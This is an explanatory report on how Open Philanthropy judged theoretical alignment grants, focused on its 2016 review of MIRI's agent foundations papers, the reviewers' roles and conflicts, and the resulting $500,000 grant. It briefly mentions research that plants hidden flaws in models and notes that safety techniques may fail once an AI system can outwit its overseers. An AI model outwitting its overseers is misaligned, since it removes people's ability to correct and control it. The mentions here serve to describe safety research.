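# Who set Open Philanthropy's standards for judging theoretical alignment proposals

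## Open Philanthropy, alignment theory and the people who judge a grant

Open Philanthropy is an American funder and adviser that directs charitable money, most of it from one couple, to causes including malaria, farm animal welfare and AI safety. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It has funded AI safety since 2015, and part of that money has gone to theoretical work on alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A theoretical alignment proposal is a plan for research whose main product is definitions, proofs or arguments rather than experiments on trained models. Over the years, Open Philanthropy has relied on several kinds of people to judge these proposals.

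### Whose money it is

The couple are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). For most of the time since then, its employees have worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures.

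When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion. Other donors contributed more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice that in 2025 before the announcement. AI safety is now a large programme. The technical team alone made more than $150 million of grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a MATS notice for trainee grantmakers.

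Legally, Open Philanthropy mostly recommends grants, and a separate body makes them, such as a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity, which holds the money and makes the final decision). In practice, the recommended grants are almost always made. Of more than 3,500 grants that Open Philanthropy had formally recommended by the time it described its process, over 99.5% went ahead, and most of the exceptions were cancelled at the grantee's request. The donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, also sit on the board that governs the company employing the grant staff, and Tuna chairs it, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*.

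The old name, Open Philanthropy, referred partly to openness, and in its early years the organisation published notes from nearly every conversation it had with experts. This "didn't scale well", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). As early as March 2017, Helen Toner added an update to *Our Grantmaking So Far* saying that Open Philanthropy no longer wrote in detail about every grant, and kept longer accounts for grants that were larger, more controversial or more interesting to its readers. So a later grant with a two-line public description may have been examined as carefully as an early one with twenty pages, and the organisation's staff may never have seen a proposal that has no public record.

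### Two ways to work on alignment

The theory in the early grants came mostly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit outside academia that turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out its agenda, the mathematics of idealised reasoning and decision-making, and defended it by analogy with chess. No computer can search every line of play to the end, so practical chess programs rely on shortcuts. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution that lays out the possible moves as a tree and works back through it. Soares and Fallenstein argued that without this description it would be hard to justify confidence in any shortcut. They wanted the same kind of foundation for general intelligence before anyone built a system whose mistakes could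 kill people. The core of the agenda is highly reliable agent design (HRAD), which seeks complete, principled descriptions of how an AI system should reason and decide. It covers how an agent should model a world that contains it, choose between actions, and reason about consequences it has not had time to compute, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than it is. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call HRAD one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

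Most other alignment research starts from deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. Engineers take a large neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, run data through it, and change the values a little at a time so that the outputs score better. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, so safety researchers in this tradition study trained models. They search for inputs that make a model misbehave, plant a hidden flaw and test whether standard safety training removes it, or monitor the network's internal activity for signs of harmful behaviour. *Request for Proposals*, Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research, includes examples of all three. The results of such work can be checked, since a method either finds the planted flaw or misses it, but success on today's models may not carry over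 to future ones. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the same call that many current techniques seem likely to fail once a system can outwit the people overseeing it, and said that solving this seemed to require a more principled theory of how AI systems behave. Theoretical work in this tradition is still about trained networks rather than ideal reasoners.

### Why theory is hard to judge

Most people do not know whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and a sensible person who had to bet would put the chance at about 10%. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this digit to show that ordinary probability theory rules out that answer. One of the theory's rules is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in logic anything implies a true mathematical statement. A perfect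 reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, which means completely sure. If the digit is not a 7, the same kind of argument forces the probability to zero.

Probability theory was built for uncertainty about facts one has not observed, such as how a coin landed. It was not built for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that follow from what one already knows but take too much work to derive. Someone unsure about a digit of pi, for example, already has all the information needed to calculate it and lacks only the time. A computer can quickly find the 87,653rd digit, but no computer will find the digit in position 10^100, and a reasoner still needs some probability to act on.

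Garrabrant and colleagues, who worked at MIRI, proposed treating probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The prices count as reasonable if no trader who uses an efficiently computable strategy and can risk only a finite amount can make unlimited profits from them. Suppose one in ten of a number's distant digits is a 7, but the market keeps charging 30 cents for a share in "this digit is a 7". A trader could keep selling shares forever, paying out 10 cents on average and gaining about 20 cents on each, so the prices have to fall towards 10 cents. The method that meets this condition, logical induction, has many other attractive properties, all of them proved. Its inventors described it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long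 run.

A mathematician can check the proofs in such a result, but no experiment would show a funder that the method is the right one. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that in this field "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". Researchers instead rely on intuition to list properties that a good reasoner ought to have, such as not being certain of anything unproved, and look at how many of them a method satisfies.

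The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to raise a measured score. Some is what he calls normal science, including mathematics, where experiments or proofs settle most disputes. The rest is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it, and where he considers humanity's record of reaching agreement much weaker. A theoretical alignment proposal usually combines the last two kinds. Its theorems are among the easiest things in science to check, but the argument that they matter for AI safety is among the hardest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about handing alignment research over to AI agents, goes further and argues that human judgement on many such tasks is systematically flawed as well as unreliable. If so, adding reviewers would not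 help much, because they would share the same errors.

When Open Philanthropy explained a 2016 grant to MIRI, it also attributed its difficulties partly to a shortage of qualified readers. It said that the institute's priorities were unusual, that its work did not always fall within an academic subfield, and that relatively few people clearly had the right context to evaluate it. Those who do have the context tend to have chosen to work on the problem themselves, or to be friends and collaborators of people who did, which makes them hard to treat as neutral.

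The value of agent foundations research also depends on what future AI is like. Open Philanthropy's advisers largely agreed in 2016 that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Someone who expected that could rate the research poorly without finding any mistakes in it.

### Three questions about the same work

Disagreements over a theoretical grant are easier to follow if one keeps apart three things that a judge might have in mind:

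- Is the work technically good? Are the proofs correct, and are they difficult or original by the standards of the nearest academic field?
- Does the work advance its own agenda, by solving or clarifying the problems its authors set themselves?
- Would the agenda, if it succeeded, reduce the risk from AI?

Some of the answers can be favorable and others not. A reader of *Logical Induction* might find the mathematics correct and original, agree that it substantially advances the study of logical uncertainty, and still think that no builder of AI systems will ever need it. A group may also have produced little so far on an agenda that matters a great deal.

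These questions also call for different judges. A logician with no interest in AI can judge whether a proof is good. To judge whether it is progress, they would have to learn what the agenda is for, which takes longer than reading one paper. Whether the agenda would reduce risk depends on forecasts about AI, and no university department trains people to answer that question. In 2016 Open Philanthropy explicitly asked how relevant MIRI's agenda was and how much progress MIRI had made on it, and treated technical quality as part of the question of progress. How to interpret its verdict depends largely on who answered which part.

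### Who gets to answer them

The most important person is normally the program officer, the staff member who finds and recommends grants in one area. The officer is usually also the grant investigator, the person who examines a particular grant. According to Toner, the investigator first gets agreement from colleagues to express "strong interest", then works out the details with the applicant, writes up the case and seeks approval from senior staff. There is no standard application form.

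Senior staff did not aim to re-examine the research. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation and at the time approved its grants with Tuna, explained why in *Projects, People and Processes* (2017). He argued that if officers have to convince a board of every project, they will propose the projects that are easy to justify rather than the ones they think best. He preferred to find people who would decide as he and Tuna would if they had more expertise, and then defer to them. A 50/40/10 rule of thumb limited this deference. Senior staff wanted to understand and support the case for at least half of an officer's portfolio. For another 40%, they only had to be able to imagine being persuaded if they knew more. The officer could recommend the last 10% without persuading them at all, as long as the risks were manageable. Up to half of a portfolio could therefore rest on arguments that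 senior staff had not accepted.

For theory, this gives one person's research taste a lot of weight. Writing about the approach in general, Karnofsky warned that everything depends on picking the right people, which he considered very hard, and that deferring to them leaves room for decisions based on relationships rather than merit. In 2025 Coefficient Giving wrote that it still relied on its program officers' qualitative judgement, even in areas that lend themselves to measurement, and that formal calculations for each grant are less informative where goals are hard to measure.

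An officer who cannot follow the mathematics needs help from someone who can. Technical advisers are researchers whom Open Philanthropy consulted regularly on AI. Its documents sometimes call their reviews "internal", although several of them worked elsewhere. They make no formal recommendations, but an adviser who talks to an officer over many months can shape the officer's idea of which problems look promising, well before any particular grant comes up. External reviewers are academics commissioned to assess particular papers, a much narrower role. In 2016 Open Philanthropy used their reports to help it judge progress, while it asked its advisers about both progress and relevance.

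For some of its largest grantees in the effective altruism community (a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers), Open Philanthropy replaced the single officer with a committee. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, staff and trusted outside advisers read material from the organisations, discussed it, and then each voted on how to divide a set budget. Open Philanthropy set each grant at the average of the votes, to leave room for individual judgement. If four members of a five-person committee gave an organisation nothing and the fifth gave it $5 million, it would receive $1 million, whereas a majority vote would have left it with nothing. The size of a grant therefore might not match any member's view or reflect a shared reason. The committee ended in February 2022.

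Whoever writes a call for proposals has a different kind of influence, because the call settles some questions before anyone applies. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, chosen in consultation with its technical advisers, and required projects either to study large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or to offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them. This requirement made a judgement about relevance to risk a condition of entry. A mathematician with a theorem about ideal reasoners would have had to argue for the connection in a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas its own evaluators knew and was not meant to identify the objectively most important directions. It also expected to fund some work outside the list, so a topic's absence is weak evidence that anyone had considered and rejected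 it.

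## The 2016 review of MIRI: who was asked which question

Before it reviewed MIRI, Open Philanthropy had helped judge a competition for AI safety grants. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run nonprofit, invited applications for about $6 million in research funding, part of a $10 million donation from Elon Musk, and received nearly 300. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Howie Lempel, then its program officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers. FLI had polled its reviewers to estimate how many proposals were high-quality. Open Philanthropy thought that significantly fewer were very strong, but still enough that $6 million would leave promising projects unfunded.

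Open Philanthropy left the choice of winners to FLI's expert panel and sent representatives to the panel's meeting in late June. They looked mainly at the proposals that depended on how much Open Philanthropy would add, and settled on $1,186,000, which was enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest. One of the 37 winning projects came from MIRI.

Karnofsky later wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had needed to pick the winners. He thought AI and machine learning researchers were best placed to judge which technical problems looked tractable and promising. This principle was hard to apply to MIRI. Karnofsky concluded in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published in September 2016, that no existing field was "the locus of relevant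 expertise" on risks from advanced AI. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about these risks than the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's own staff, so some of the best-informed people available were the applicants.

### The reviewers and their history with MIRI

Nick Beckstead led the investigation, although he was the program officer for scientific research. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, particularly how it might make advanced AI safer. He also had many conversations with MIRI's staff. In its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy mostly used "we" to mean Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky, who was then its executive director.

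Four technical advisers reviewed MIRI's work. MIRI (2016) listed them as Christopher Olah of Google Brain, Amodei of OpenAI, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford. For an outside view, Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student, whom it did not name.

In the 2016 review, Amodei and Steinhardt were in effect judging one side of an argument they had already had with MIRI about its strategy, at an October 2013 meeting that Karnofsky called. In the transcript from MIRI (2014), Karnofsky opens by saying that he often talked with the two of them about how bad MIRI's strategy seemed, and that he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why. Steinhardt's view, according to a summary of the disagreements from MIRI (2014), was that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI, while statistical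 ones could be very robust. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI answered that nobody could make an AI system safe by watching it behave nicely and extrapolating statistically. He thought it would need principled probabilistic reasoning and a goal that people could inspect.

Other people in the process had friendlier connections to MIRI. Christiano had worked with its researchers, and Dewey had been a research associate there. In 2015, Open Philanthropy disclosed that MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two research analysts at GiveWell, Open Philanthropy's parent at the time.

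### What they read

MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months. All belonged to highly reliable agent design:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, on how a computer proof system can reason about its own proofs (HOL is the logic it uses).
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft on logical uncertainty.
- *Inductive Coherence*, on giving mathematical statements probabilities that respect the logical relations between them.
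- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on predicting the results of computations that may take a very long time to finish.
- Logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, rather than simply MIRI's five best pieces of work, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would be likely to contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped to write. An email to Beckstead that Soares (2016) published in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* shows that he had counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as a single result, and that his fifth item was a paper on a problem in game theory. He thought that paper had at least a 40% chance of a "good" rating from an outside reviewer, better odds than he gave any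 of the four papers that Open Philanthropy sent out.

Two advisers and two outsiders reviewed each of the four written papers, except the HOL paper, which had only one outside reviewer because Open Philanthropy struggled to find people with the right background. No outsider reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who wrote reviews. Christiano was therefore the only one of the four advisers to formally assess the result, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work.

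Once the reviews were in, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to discuss the quality and relevance of the research. Open Philanthropy did not list any of the outside academics among those present.

### How Beckstead divided the questions

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead emailed Soares to explain what he planned to ask each group. The advisers' questionnaire later added an optional section on technical matters, so the division came out as follows:

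| Question | Outside academics | Technical advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the argument reasonable? | Yes | Optional |
| Are the results new? | Yes | Optional |
| How hard were they to get? | Yes | Optional |
| Do they improve the theory of reasoning? | Yes | No |
| How far do they advance MIRI's agenda? | No | Yes |
| Would more results like these reduce AI risk? | No | Yes |

The outsiders could comment on a result's importance, but Beckstead asked only whether it improved understanding of reasoning "under deductive limitations", such as betting on a distant digit of pi. He explicitly left AI risk out of their question.

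Both questionnaires appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to estimate, for example, whether a graduate student in their department could make comparable progress in a month. In the advisers' questionnaire, it marked the section on significance "most important". That section covered whether the obstacle that concerned MIRI was real, how much the paper would help if it was, and whether another approach would do better. At the end, the advisers rated the work against other ways of developing safe AI.

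Under this arrangement, the advisers were the only reviewers who could assess whether MIRI's work was relevant to AI risk. An outside reviewer's praise could raise Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI's technical ability without strengthening the case that the agenda mattered. This happened with the HOL paper, which impressed its outside reviewer, while both advisers doubted that practical AI systems would face the problem it addressed.

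The advisers could call a paper "less promising than usual", and they also decided what counted as usual. One of them used the proposals to FLI's competition as a benchmark. All four had also just published their own alternative to MIRI's research agenda, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with two co-authors. Karnofsky (2016), in a post of the same name, described the four as friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy and recommended the paper as a guide to the research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund.

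The wording of the advisers' form may also have mattered. It included questions about how each paper could turn out to be relevant, or irrelevant, to "the safety of future ML [machine learning] systems". This took for granted what kind of AI people would need to make safe, which was partly in dispute. Advisers could still object to the premise, and two of them wrote that the work might become relevant if AI developed very differently from what they expected.

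Beckstead's question about progress also changed before it reached the form. He had planned to ask how far a result advanced MIRI's agenda, regardless of whether the agenda was any good. The closest question on the form was how much the paper did about the obstacle, assuming the obstacle was real. To answer it, an adviser had to know what MIRI thought the obstacle was. Soares had predicted that the advisers other than Christiano would be uncomfortable with this because they would not feel they understood why MIRI cared so much about logical uncertainty. Two of the four adviser reviews that Open Philanthropy published support his prediction, since in each the adviser wrote of having to speculate or extrapolate about MIRI's reasons.

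Soares also expected MIRI to do worse on the question about risk than on the question about progress. He put the chance that an adviser would rate *Inductive Coherence* "good" at 45% for progress and 20% for reducing AI risk. For the HOL paper, his figures were 50% and 15%.

### What they concluded

The advisers generally did not believe that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from advanced AI. Some thought that solutions could help but would be difficult to find. There was a strong consensus among the advisers that the work's usefulness was doubtful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy used "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

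That consensus was about one scenario, and not necessarily the most likely one. In the same year, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by any method. If the chance was exactly 10%, there was a 90% chance that the advisers' strongest objection would not apply. However, he wrote that without the possibility of transformative AI so soon, he would not have given the cause such high priority that year. The advisers thought MIRI's work was least useful in the same scenario that made AI safety urgent for Open Philanthropy.

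Open Philanthropy reported that, in assessing MIRI's progress, both advisers and outsiders found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. It named the HOL paper as a notable exception because the paper's outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. *Optimal Predictors* received very mixed reviews.

Open Philanthropy then asked the advisers how much work the papers represented altogether. It summarised their discussion by saying that the total was about what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" in one to three years. The advisers thought such a student would have been substantially more productive with a supervisor.

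This is a severe but imprecise judgement on four papers, with seven authors between them, and an unpublished result. It was Open Philanthropy's paraphrase of a conversation among its own advisers, and it applied to a selection weighted towards newer staff, not to everything MIRI had produced.

Open Philanthropy concluded from the review that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it would consider supporting. Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative" and said it was not confident that it fully understood MIRI's research. It did not publish its detailed reasoning with the grant, but planned to do so later.

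### How Open Philanthropy handled disagreement

Open Philanthropy described reviews and discussion but did not mention a vote. After talking to other reviewers, at least one adviser wrote an update describing a connection they had not fully appreciated between logical uncertainty and the errors machine learning systems make on unfamiliar data, but still rated the paper low.

Christiano was the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work and had been thinking about the relevant topics the longest. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem more deeply and have a better sense of how MIRI could help solve it. He might also have seen more in MIRI's research because he had worked with MIRI, but Open Philanthropy did not mention this possibility in its account.

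Christiano's optimism was also only relative. One adviser doubted that the problem behind the HOL paper would affect practical AI systems, and cited Christiano's published view in support. Open Philanthropy kept the negative verdict rather than adopting Christiano's overall opinion, and gave that opinion no fixed weight. But it was less sure of the verdict because Christiano, its longest-standing expert, was more hopeful. That uncertainty became one of its arguments for making a grant at all.

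Before seeing any reviews, MIRI raised a more basic objection. It predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without far more back-and-forth than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was right, their lack of enthusiasm was weak evidence against MIRI. But a group that had achieved nothing could have made the same prediction, so it did not help MIRI's case much either. Open Philanthropy reported the prediction and said it saw no compelling alternative, beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI's staff and other safety researchers.

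### Why $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its reservations about agent foundations, and recommended $500,000 instead, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the grant to August 2016, and MIRI described the grant as its largest to date.

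Some of the arguments for giving MIRI any money concerned the research. Open Philanthropy's verdict might be wrong, and MIRI was less likely than most researchers to find money elsewhere. MIRI was also unusually pessimistic about how hard it would be to make AI safe, and Open Philanthropy thought it useful for some people in the field to focus on how standard approaches could fail. The work might also improve. In May 2016, MIRI had announced a second agenda, focused on machine learning, which Open Philanthropy had not thoroughly reviewed because MIRI had done very little work on it.

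Other arguments would have applied even if every paper in the review had been worthless:

- MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem in depth since at least 2001, when very few others were. The advisers and the decision-makers generally agreed that it should receive some support in recognition of this.
- It had inspired or helped other people doing useful work, and had given substantial early support to two of Open Philanthropy's other grantees.
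- It shared Open Philanthropy's values, especially its commitment to effective altruism, and could put money to use on AI risk straight away.
- Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for much more. It thought this deserved a "participation grant", though not one of $500,000.

Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It also worried that MIRI's staff had little contact with academia and very little hands-on experience of machine learning.

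Open Philanthropy wrote that one could make a case for a grant of anywhere between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and that it chose the amount that would "most accurately signal" its attitude. The amount was similar to what it expected to give to strong academic groups, though not the very strongest. Open Philanthropy warned readers not to infer that MIRI's research alone was worth as much as those groups' research. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, written for the next grant, adds that a larger sum in 2016 might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it intended, because it had made few other grants in AI safety by then.

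### The tests for renewal

MIRI did not have to meet any stated research target in the first year. Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance that it would renew the grant in 2017, since it could answer its main questions better over a longer period and MIRI would find steady support easier to plan around. It expected to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. To renew at that point, it would probably need to see at least one of the following:

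- a stronger case for the relevance of agent foundations, and one that was easier to evaluate;
- impressive results from the machine learning agenda;
- new benefits of some other kind.

Elsewhere in the same account, Open Philanthropy set a stricter condition, saying it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case that MIRI's research was valuable. Under the list above, MIRI could have qualified through other good effects, even if the case for its research had not improved. Open Philanthropy did not say who would judge whether the case had become stronger. It renewed and increased the grant in October 2017, partly because of a very positive review of logical induction, the one result that no outsider had reviewed in 2016.

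## What the 2016 reviewers wrote and how MIRI answered

Open Philanthropy published nine anonymous reviews of the three papers that MIRI had already made public. These were all five outside reviews of those papers and four reviews by three of Open Philanthropy's four advisers. Open Philanthropy's own account of the grant contains only high-level conclusions, so the reviews are the best evidence of what its reviewers wanted from theoretical work. In September 2016 Soares published 24 replies to passages in the reviews. MIRI drafted the replies after Open Philanthropy had made its decision, so they could not have affected it.

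### A program that checks its successors

*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, got the best reviews. It concerns software that rewrites itself. Suppose a program installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version will do the same for its successor, so the first program has to rely on the conclusions of a program that reasons the same way. Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule this out in full generality, because no consistent logical system powerful enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that everything an equally strong system might prove is true.

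Fallenstein and Kumar avoided this problem by dividing trust into levels. A system at level n assumes that n extremely large infinite sets exist, nested one inside another. A system at level n + 1 can accept whatever a system at level n proves. A program that starts at level 10 can approve a successor at level 9, which can approve one at level 8, until the levels run out. They also wrote a prototype that produces the necessary proofs automatically.

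Open Philanthropy's outside reviewer knew of no earlier general-purpose proof system that could support a tower of any chosen height. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, since it takes both metamathematics and software skills, and few people have either at the level required. One of the 20 could probably do the programming in well under a year, although planning it took real conceptual leaps. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program and did not seem to have built the proof checker that such a program would need. Soares agreed, and said that Kumar was leading a follow-up project with support from FLI, but that it was going slowly because HOL itself needed work.

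The two advisers were less enthusiastic because they had to rate the paper as safety research. One called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it "Less promising than usual". The other rated it "Fairly typical". This adviser found MIRI's assumptions about future AI somewhat less plausible than those behind some other safety research, but thought the case for relevance was significantly stronger if one granted the assumptions.

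### Sensible guesses before the proof arrives

In *Inductive Coherence* (2016), Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues studied how to assign probabilities to statements that one could in principle work out, such as "this slow program will output 3". The ordinary rules of probability describe a reasoner who has had unlimited time to think. A weaker requirement would let a program keep revising its probabilities, as long as they obey the rules in the end. But a program could meet this requirement while giving nonsense answers about each statement until it found a proof.

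Garrabrant and colleagues therefore added conditions on the answers along the way. Write Mₙ(φ) for the probability that the program gives to statement φ in its nth round of thinking. Take three lists of statements that a fast program could write out, and suppose that for every n, one can prove that exactly one of the nth statements φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, whether or not one can prove which. The main condition is that as n grows,

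Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) → 1.

The program has to pick up the pattern and deal with the nth statements by about round n, even if the proof that they exclude one another is far too long to find by then. Two further conditions require that the probability of a contradiction fall to zero and that probabilities converge along any such list in which each statement implies the next.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program meeting all three conditions exists. It runs randomly chosen programs, treats their outputs as claims, and keeps each claim unless it can show that the claim contradicts what it has already accepted. They acknowledged a large gap, which is that the conditions cover only logical patterns. The program need not give a 10% probability to a distant digit of pi being a 7, because that pattern is statistical.

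The first of Open Philanthropy's two outside reviewers thought the theorems seemed correct and the paper was clear, but did not find it particularly interesting. The reviewer saw no reason to care about lists in which each statement implies the next, and objected that the method's running time was double-exponential. A method that takes 2^(2^n) steps, for example, needs more than four billion at n = 5. The reviewer had also looked, "not very carefully", at two or three other MIRI papers, and concluded that their authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer was, however, "quite enthusiastic" about the general area.

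The second reviewer was "not extremely impressed" but considered the paper's significance largely subjective. They wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older ones did not. They also took the paper to be an attempt to give that distant digit of pi a probability of about one in ten, which Garrabrant and colleagues said their method might fail to do. MIRI may be partly at fault for the misunderstanding, since the reviewer also complained that the abstract did not state the main result clearly.

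Soares accepted that the lack of examples was a weakness and gave an example. Arithmetic has infinitely many standard axioms, and some earlier methods treat them as independent guesses. Those methods give zero probability to all the axioms being true together, so they cannot be used to reason on the assumption that arithmetic is true. *Inductive Coherence* avoids this problem. Soares also agreed with an adviser who had criticised a MIRI blog post for implying that the axioms of probability alone require certainty about anything provable. That follows only if the probabilities must also respect the logical relations between statements.

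### Learning from results that come late

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) approached logical uncertainty through statistics in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. They imagined a forecaster who consults several experts and has to learn from their records which one to trust. This is difficult because results take longer and longer to arrive as the computations grow.

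Their main example uses fair coins. The experts predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and they learn how a coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. The best possible expert always gives heads a 50% chance. A "gambler" always predicts heads with certainty. The penalty for each prediction is the square of the error, so the best expert loses 0.25 every time and the gambler loses either 0 or 1. If the first four coins land tails, tails, heads, tails, their total losses are:

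| Coin | Result | Predictions | Best expert's total | Gambler's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tails | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | Tails | 10 | 2.75 | 11 |
| 3 | Heads | 100 | 27.75 | 11 |
| 4 | Tails | 1,000 | 277.75 | 1,011 |

Whenever the latest coin lands heads, the gambler appears to be the better expert, however badly the gambler did on earlier coins. Garrabrant and colleagues solved this with an algorithm, EvOp. It compares two experts only on predictions that they made after learning the result of the previous prediction in the comparison, so a thousand bets on one coin count as one. If some expert always makes the best possible predictions, EvOp's predictions eventually match that expert's. This can take an extremely long time, and Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that calling their limits on it "weak" was "an understatement".

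This paper got the worst reviews. One outside reviewer thought that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive its main results "in a day or two". The other thought that an expert, such as a junior professor or postdoc, would need a couple of weeks to replicate them and perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof. The first reviewer knew of no earlier work on unbounded delays, while the second cited published theorems that covered them.

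The lower estimate depends on a questionable description of the paper. The reviewer who gave it wrote that the main result was an algorithm that finishes in finite time. That is easy to achieve, but the main theorem is about convergence to the best expert. Soares did not press the point, and said that the algorithm was "pretty easy to come up with" and that he agreed with almost all of the review.

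### Faults conceded and objections rebutted

The reviewer who gave the higher estimate also found several problems in the proof of the main theorem, and concluded that the proof could probably be repaired but that nobody could rely on the result as written. One step applied a bound that holds for a fixed number to a random quantity. Another assumed without proof that a sequence of random events was a Markov chain, meaning that each event depends on the past only through the one before it.

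Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, wrote clarifications, and MIRI updated the paper. In the revised version, Garrabrant and colleagues called one of their definitions "somewhat ill-defined" in a footnote and tightened it. They also worked out the bound separately for each fixed value, as the reviewer had suggested, but did not change the theorem. Soares also conceded that the paper's notation was more unusual than necessary, because its authors were not "natives to this subfield". The reviewer also objected that MIRI misdescribed some existing results as applying only to bounded delays, but that description remains in the revised paper.

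MIRI answered another of this reviewer's objections much better. The reviewer asked why the paper ignored the simplest algorithm, exponentially weighted averaging. This method follows a weighted average of the experts' predictions and reduces an expert's weight exponentially as its losses add up. Soares replied that the coin example was designed to make this method fail. The figures in the table support this. In a simple version of the method, each unit of loss divides an expert's weight by about 2.7. After the third coin the gambler is 16.75 units ahead, so it has about 19 million times the weight of the best expert, and the algorithm is almost certain that the fourth coin will land heads. Changing how much old losses count can fix this example, but the new version then fails in an environment where the runs of predictions grow faster.

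The other outside reviewer doubted the coin argument for a different reason. Before the coins land, nobody can expect the gambler to beat the best expert, so the best expert has no regret on average. This is correct if one picks the rival in advance, but Garrabrant and colleagues compared each forecaster with whichever expert turned out best afterwards. If a second gambler always bets on tails, one of the two gamblers will be ahead of the best expert after every coin. Soares did not address this objection, but his answer about weighted averaging still holds, because that algorithm reacts to the losses that actually occur.

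### What the advisers were testing for

The advisers' ratings appear to come from a fixed scale. One adviser placed *Inductive Coherence* between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual", and another gave the same two phrases as alternatives for *Asymptotic Convergence*. No published rating was higher than "Fairly typical". Several tests recur from paper to paper in the advisers' explanations and the outside reviews.

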